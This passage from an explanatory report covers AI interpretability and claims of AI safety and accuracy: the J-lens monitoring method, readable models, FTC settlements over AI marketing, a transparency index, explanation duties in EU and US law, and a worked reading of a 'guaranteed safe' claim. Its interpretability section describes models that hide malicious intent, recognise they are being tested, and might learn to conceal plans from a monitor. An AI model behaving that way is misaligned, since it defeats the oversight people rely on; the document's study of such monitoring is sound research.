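The J-lens captures at most 10 per cent of the variation in the network's internal values. There is no agreed way to measure what share of the network's behaviour that part accounts for, and a small part of the variation can matter a great deal. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the internal representation of an unstated step into the part the J-lens captures and the rest. Swapping the captured part, typically 10 to 15 per cent of that representation's variation, changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent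 for swapping the rest.

Still, much of the model's processing seems to happen outside the J-lens directions. When researchers suppressed these directions, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer ordinary multiple-choice questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, and find answers in a passage about as well as before. The J-lens also misses ideas that have no single-word name, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers.

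Outsiders can partly check the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but outsiders can't freely repeat the main experiments because Claude's weights are not public.

### Could interpretability support a safety guarantee?

The optimistic argument is that a model must do its complicated planning somewhere. If harmful plans always pass through internal values people can read, a monitor could catch them even when the model writes nothing suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues report some encouraging cases. In a model trained to write malicious code, the J-lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed these words, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that the test had otherwise missed.

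Developers could use the J-lens to look for signs that a model recognises a test, even if the model doesn't mention this in its reasoning. The J-lens also takes little compute, so a company could use it to choose which of its models' conversations people should review.

But Gurnee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that such monitoring is sufficient. Repetition in training might make a harmful behaviour automatic, like continuing a text in Spanish, so that it no longer shows up in the J-lens. The J-lens could also miss a plan that depends on an idea with no single-word name. And if developers train a model to avoid suspicious readings, it might learn to hide its plan instead of abandoning it.

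A guarantee would have to cover everything the explanation leaves out. The compact proofs described earlier do this for very small transformers, but the allowances for unexplained parts quickly become too large. Even a swap that worked in every case would confirm only one cause of an answer and could not rule out others.

Interpretability could more realistically contribute evidence to a safety case. Developers could train models to misbehave in known ways and measure how often a team using the J-lens finds the problem. With enough models, this would give a detection rate, but only for misbehaviour similar to what they planted.

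### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models simple enough to read instead of explaining models they can't understand. If an explanation matched the original model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a defendant or loan applicant can't know whether hers is one of them. A readable model serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is always faithful to the model.

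Rudin's best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, whose formula is secret. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if any of these is true:

- He is male and aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

Researchers found this rule about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County. Rudin argues that simple models often match complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns. Columns such as income or prior offences already contain much of the useful information, so a complex model may have little to add. But a single pixel means almost nothing, so an image classifier has to build its own concepts from thousands of them. Like vericoding, simple models offer little for tasks such as translation, where nobody can write down the rules.

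Even for data in tables, a weighted sum of 500 columns isn't really readable, and simple models won't always be as accurate as complex ones. But a bank can try a simple model first and measure how much less accurate it is than a neural network. If the difference is small, it is hard to justify using a network that nobody can read.

A readable model can still be unfair. Slack and colleagues cite work showing that bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model, because variables are correlated. The rule above doesn't mention race, but if police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, the number of recorded offences will partly reflect the patrols. Still, a defendant can see that the rule uses this number, and can challenge it if the court has counted wrongly.

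## What happened when vendors' claims were checked?

Rudin published her rule, so anyone can test it against court records, but buyers of commercial AI systems often have little more than the vendor's description. In a few cases, US authorities have challenged vendors over the evidence for their advertising claims. The four below all ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

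### One error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". A hallucination is false content that a model states confidently. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) reports that at least four major hospitals were sending patient data to Pieces in real time, and that the state's investigation found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". The announcement gives no corrected rate.

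A rate this low is hard to measure. By the rule of three, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to support the rate with 95 per cent confidence. If a doctor took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the check would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. An automated check would be faster, but if it caught only half of the errors, the true rate would be about twice the measured one.

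It also matters whether a rate of one severe error per 100,000 refers to summaries or statements. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day, each containing 20 statements. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean one every 200 days, while one per 100,000 statements would mean one every ten days.

Under the settlement, Pieces must define any such metric and explain how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor, according to Fox in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The state could have sought up to $10,000 per violation, but the agreement includes no civil penalties, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that its published rate was accurate, and that the state's press release misrepresents the agreement.

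### "98 percent" accurate

Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company claimed the tool was over 98 per cent accurate across all types of AI-generated text. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found it only 53 per cent accurate on general-purpose content.

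The explanation is that the model had learned from abstracts of scholarly articles, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text and other plain writing. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* adds that, according to the complaint, Workado had not built or trained the model and had never tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted.

The coin-toss comparison may be unfair to the tool. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes the 53 per cent as the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the model classified correctly. If it also classified every human text correctly, it would be right 76.5 per cent of the time on an even mix of the two, still well below the claimed 98 per cent. Judging the detector also requires knowing how often it mislabels human writing as AI-generated.

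The FTC alleged that Workado's claim was "false, misleading, or non-substantiated". Lack of substantiation matters most for claims of proof, because a company must have evidence when it makes a claim and can't defend a guess by showing later that it was right. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. The proposed order also required Workado to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim.

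### "Zero" bias and "all" weapons

IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security systems, claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had no adequate evidence for this and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of them, not on millions of faces as advertised. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that NIST's test results undermined the company's claims.

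No finite test could have supported IntelliVision's claim of "zero" bias, and the claim doesn't specify how bias is measured. Suppose a door lock wrongly rejects 1 per cent of residents of either sex, but wrongly admits 0.1 per cent of male strangers and 0.3 per cent of female ones. The lock is unbiased if only wrongful rejections are counted, but it wrongly admits female strangers at three times the rate of male ones. The FTC's final order allows IntelliVision to make claims about accuracy or bias only if it has competent and reliable testing to support them.

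Evolv makes AI-powered security scanners, which it had installed in more than 800 US schools. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed in its advertising that the scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. One missed weapon is enough to refute a claim to detect them all, and in October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student.

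School officials responded by making the scanners more sensitive, which led to a false alarm rate of 50 per cent. In a school of 1,000 unarmed students, that would mean about 500 needless searches every morning. A scanner that sounded the alarm for everyone would detect every weapon, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate.

The proposed settlement would ban Evolv from making unsupported claims about detecting weapons. It would also let certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

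### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI marketing, but those it resolved in 2026 mostly involved cruder claims. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes a January settlement with Growth Cave. In March the start-up Air AI and its owners accepted a ban on selling business opportunities, after allegations about promised earnings and refunds. According to CFO Dive, the order includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over allegations that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

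The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) calls the FTC's current policy a "dual approach". The FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do, but still pursues companies that make false statements about those capabilities. DiResta, in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, explains that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directs the FTC to review its earlier orders and seek changes to any that unduly burden innovation. The FTC has already set aside its order against a company called Rytr.

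On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) contrasts this with the agency's earlier focus on claims about capabilities. According to DiResta, the FTC reasons that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to be designed to produce truthful outputs, so a company may be deceiving them if it distorts outputs for undisclosed purposes. Such distortion would be much harder to check for than Workado's 98 per cent claim, because an investigator can run a detector on a sample of texts but would have to infer what a chatbot was designed to do from its behaviour or the company's internal documents.

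### "Proven before they are allowed through"

None of these companies claimed to have a mathematical proof, but Midas, the start-up mentioned earlier, promises results that are "proven before they are allowed through" to real-world systems. BetaNews reports that Midas has raised $10 million and that all 11 members of its founding team won medals at international olympiads in mathematics or informatics. The company plans to verify AI models' outputs, data pipelines and internal reasoning steps, starting in biotechnology, defence, hardware design and finance.

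The article gives evidence that Midas has talent and money, but not yet that it has a proof. It contains no theorem, specification, proof checker or test result. Few funding announcements include these, and Midas may have published them elsewhere or shown them to customers privately, so their absence is no reason to think the promise false. But readers can't check the promise from the article, whereas Amazon's policy checker and Mobileye's following distance at least rely on formal rules that others can dispute.

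The promise is more plausible for chip design than for biotechnology. Engineers have verified chip designs for decades, and a chip has an exact specification. In a data pipeline, Midas could prove that every record has a valid date, but not that a doctor's diagnosis is right. In biotechnology, it would need a model of living cells, which is also the difficulty with proofs about synthetic DNA.

A customer would also need to know what share of outputs Midas's gate approves. If it approved 2 per cent of a bank's outputs, people would still have to deal with the other 98 per cent, however good the proofs were.

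### Points for disclosure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides a published measure for checking claims of transparency. It scored companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. Scores ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this edition as the latest.

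The fall does not compare like with like, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

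The index measures how much developers disclose. A developer earns a point for publishing an evaluation of its model's risks, even if the model did badly, and another for disclosing how much water the training used. None of the 100 points is for being able to explain how the model reached a particular answer.

Disclosure still matters for judging other evidence, such as test scores. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so a buyer can't tell from a high score whether the model solved the problems or had seen them before.

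### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act also uses "transparency" for several different duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the transparency duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Document general-purpose models and summarise their training data | Regulators, companies that build on the model, and the public | 2 August 2025 |
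| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Users | 2 August 2026 |
| Make a high-risk system transparent enough to interpret its output | The organisation using it, such as a bank | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if it is part of a regulated product |
| Explain a significant decision based on certain high-risk systems | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably with little effect until the high-risk rules apply |

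The first two duties don't require anyone to explain an output. A post-hoc explanation could help with the third, since the instructions for a high-risk system must describe any features it has for explaining its output. But the instructions must also state the system's accuracy, which can't be determined from an explanation of a single output.

The last duty entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A list of credits from SHAP might cover some of those elements, but it can't cover the system's role because it doesn't show whether a loan officer considered the score carefully or simply accepted it.

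European data protection law already gives people a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that sending her a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

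The word "actually" is a problem for explanations that are merely plausible, such as a chatbot's later account of its own answer. But the Court suggested that telling people how much different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. A company can find this out by rerunning the model with altered data, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Such a post-hoc explanation would probably satisfy the ruling if it came from the model that made the decision. SHAP's credits alone probably would not, because they don't reliably show how changing the data would affect the result.

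In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to describe "the factors actually considered or scored". For lenders that use a scoring system, it suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average points | Difference |
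|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | −15 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 18 | −8 |
| Past loans repaid | 42 | 40 | +2 |

The lender would report income and years at the current address. For a system that simply adds up points, these differences are exactly the credits given by the version of SHAP that ignores links between factors. A post-hoc calculation is therefore faithful here and should satisfy the rule.

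A neural network has no separate points for each factor, and the version of SHAP that keeps the links between factors can give credit to one the model never uses. A lender that reported such a factor would be giving a false reason. Lenders also don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice that lists only "income" can be lawful. It would be more useful to tell the applicant that they would have got the loan with another £3,000 a year.

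### Reading "our assistant is mathematically guaranteed safe"

Suppose a vendor uses this sentence to sell a bank an AI assistant that can open customers' records and send email. The bank's staff will use it to handle complaints. The bank asks the vendor's engineers what they have proven and uses their answers to fill in the four parts of the claim.

| Part | In the advertisement | After questioning |
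|---|---|---|
| Property | "Safe" | No record is opened unless that customer's complaint is assigned to the employee who is logged in |
| System | "Our assistant" | Version 4.2 of the gateway, a small program between the assistant and the database |
| Assumptions | None | The assistant can't reach the database any other way, the logins and the list of assigned complaints are correct, and the compiler, operating system and hardware work properly |
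| Checker | "Mathematically" | Lean's kernel, with the proof rechecked by an outside laboratory |

An honest version of the claim would be:

"We have proven that version 4.2 of our gateway never opens a customer's record for the assistant unless that customer's complaint is assigned to the logged-in employee. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests. It assumes that the assistant has no other access to the database, that the logins and the list of assigned complaints are correct, and that the compiler, operating system and hardware work properly. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and an outside laboratory has rechecked it. We have not proven anything about the assistant's advice or its emails."

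This is more modest than what was advertised, but it is worth paying for because it limits which records the assistant can open if it makes a mistake or is manipulated. The last sentence matters most to the bank. A further rule could limit whom the assistant may email, but the bank will need tests to learn how often it gives customers bad advice.

Before signing, the bank should request:

- the specification, in both its formal version and plain English, so that its own staff can look for cases the rule misses,
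- the proof files, the list of axioms and instructions for running the checker,
- the full list of assumptions, with the evidence for each, such as a security test of whether the assistant can bypass the gateway,
- a diagram of the whole product that marks which parts the proof covers, with their version numbers,
- test reports for everything else, including how the vendor chose the cases, how many there were, who judged the answers and how many were wrong,
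- the share of legitimate requests that the gateway blocks,
- a list of the updates that would require a new proof or new tests, and a promise to repeat them,
- a contract that repeats the vendor's claim word for word and lets the bank cancel if it turns out to be false.
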